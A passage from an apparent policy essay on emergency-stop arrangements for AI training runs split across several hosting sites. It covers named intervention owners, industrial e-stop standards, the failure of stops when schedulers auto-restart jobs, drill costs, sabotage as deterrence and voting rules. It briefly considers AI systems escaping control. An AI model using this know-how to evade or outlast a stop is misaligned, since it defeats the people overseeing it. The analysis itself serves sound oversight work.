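The named person is what CSET calls an intervention owner, and needs both the legal authority to stop the machines and a working login or key. The clause should also specify who acts if the developer doesn't answer the phone, because that may be when the hosts need the clause.

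A developer has some reason to sign such a clause. If a host is going to shut down in a panic one day, the developer is better off with a procedure that saves the checkpoint and sets when the machines come back. But the clause would give several companies, possibly including a rival, an agreed way to halt the developer's most valuable project, so it would need a penalty for calling a stop in bad faith. It would also work only if partners were willing to use it, and one whose government opposed the stop might ignore it.

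A 2025 RAND Europe report on emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system also argues for planning ahead. It divides the response into detecting the problem, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it, and recommends deciding on warning signs and escalation routes before an incident. The report concerns systems that act on their own, so only part of it applies to a training run that is going as planned. The advice on escalation applies best, since the hosts in a four-site run may not know of each other.

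In another 2025 RAND paper, Michael Vermeer examined last resorts against an AI that had already spread around the world, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet. He found them unpromising and extremely damaging, which is a good reason to be able to stop a model while it still depends on a few large buildings.

### What industry already requires of an emergency stop

Factories have long needed to stop machines reliably, and two international standards, ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1, cover much of the problem. They allow two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts the power at once, like a hard stop of a training run. The other brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, like a clean stop followed by opening the breakers. The designer chooses between them according to the danger.

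The standards also require an emergency stop to override all the machine's other functions and to be available at all times. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, which has to be restarted deliberately by a person. AI training systems break this last rule by design, because their software treats a killed job as a fault and retries it within minutes. A stop order that blocks the scheduler from restarting the job until a named person clears it would fix this, and engineers who controlled the scheduler could probably add one in a few days.

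Chemical plants and refineries follow another standard, IEC 61511. It expects the shutdown system to be independent enough of the ordinary controls that one failure doesn't disable both. In a training run the ordinary controls are the developer's software, so the equivalent is a way for the host to stop the machines without it. The standard also requires regular tests, because a shutdown system can be broken for months without anyone noticing. If it silently breaks λ times a year on average, and a test every T years finds and repairs the fault, then the chance that it is broken when someone needs it is roughly

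λ × T / 2

If a site's stop procedure silently breaks once every four years, perhaps because the named person has left or a password has changed, yearly tests would leave it broken about 12% of the time. The procedures at all four sites would then all work at once only about 60% of the time. With tests every three months, the figures would be about 3% and 88%. The fault rate is invented, but frequent tests matter more when there are more sites.

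A drill would be cheap. At the rate Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX, 100,000 GPUs cost about $12.6 million a day, so leaving them all idle for half an hour costs about $260,000. Just after a checkpoint, one host could withhold its machines without warning the engineers on duty. Without such a drill, the host can't know how long its site takes to stop, whether the automatic retries bring the job back, or whether the other three sites stall or keep training.

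Someone other than the host should confirm the result. Barnett and colleagues consider both inspections and continuous monitoring, by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras, ready to use. Confirming that chips are idle is easier than confirming that they aren't training, since an inspector doesn't have to work out what the chips are doing. But keeping them idle means the host can't rent the machines to anyone else while the stop lasts.

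### Sabotage as a deterrent

All these measures need some cooperation from the developer, the host or the host's government, but in 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that does not. They argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain a decisive advantage, and that this threat could keep the major powers from racing. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The strategy also includes keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

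Sabotage has serious weaknesses as a way to stop a particular run. It is a hard stop at best, and it leaves the developer with its checkpoints and a strong motive to continue. A run spread across several sites is harder to attack than one on a single campus, and a decoupled run would survive the loss of one site. The attacked country might also retaliate, and could easily mistake the sabotage for the start of a wider attack.

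The threat also changes what companies build. The defenses that Emirati officials have considered since Iran's attacks, such as spreading out their AI campus, would also make a lawful stop harder. Fear of sabotage might push rivals toward an agreement with inspections, which Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably welcome, but it could just as easily push them toward secrecy.

### False alarms, abuse and cost

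How easily a stop should happen depends on how much a mistaken one costs. For a run on 100,000 GPUs, a day's pause wastes about $12.6 million in rent, or 1% of the rent for a 100-day run. Counting only rent, the pause would be worthwhile if it had more than about a one-in-eight chance of preventing $100 million in harm, the economic damage that counts as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. For a harm of $10 billion, one chance in 800 would be enough. A delay may also lose the developer sales or its lead over a competitor, which would raise both thresholds.

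Short pauses are therefore easy to justify on fairly weak evidence, but long ones aren't. An 18-day pause, as long as the one Anthropic's models went through, would waste about $230 million. A stop could instead expire automatically after a day or two unless a court or regulator renews it with better evidence. This rule would also limit political abuse, because an official who wanted to punish a company could not keep its machines idle for long without explaining why.

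The number of people who have to agree matters as well. Suppose that three parties can each call a stop, that each has a 10% chance of calling one without good reason, and that each has a 10% chance of failing to act when there is a real danger:

| Rule | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three can stop the run | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
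| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27% |

The table assumes that the parties make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because hosts in the same country answer to the same government and read the same news. Still, a rule of two out of three looks like a reasonable default for a run across several companies. Today's arrangements are closer to the bottom row. Ending a decoupled run against the developer's wishes would require nearly every host to act, and the partner in the Gulf could prevent it by doing nothing.
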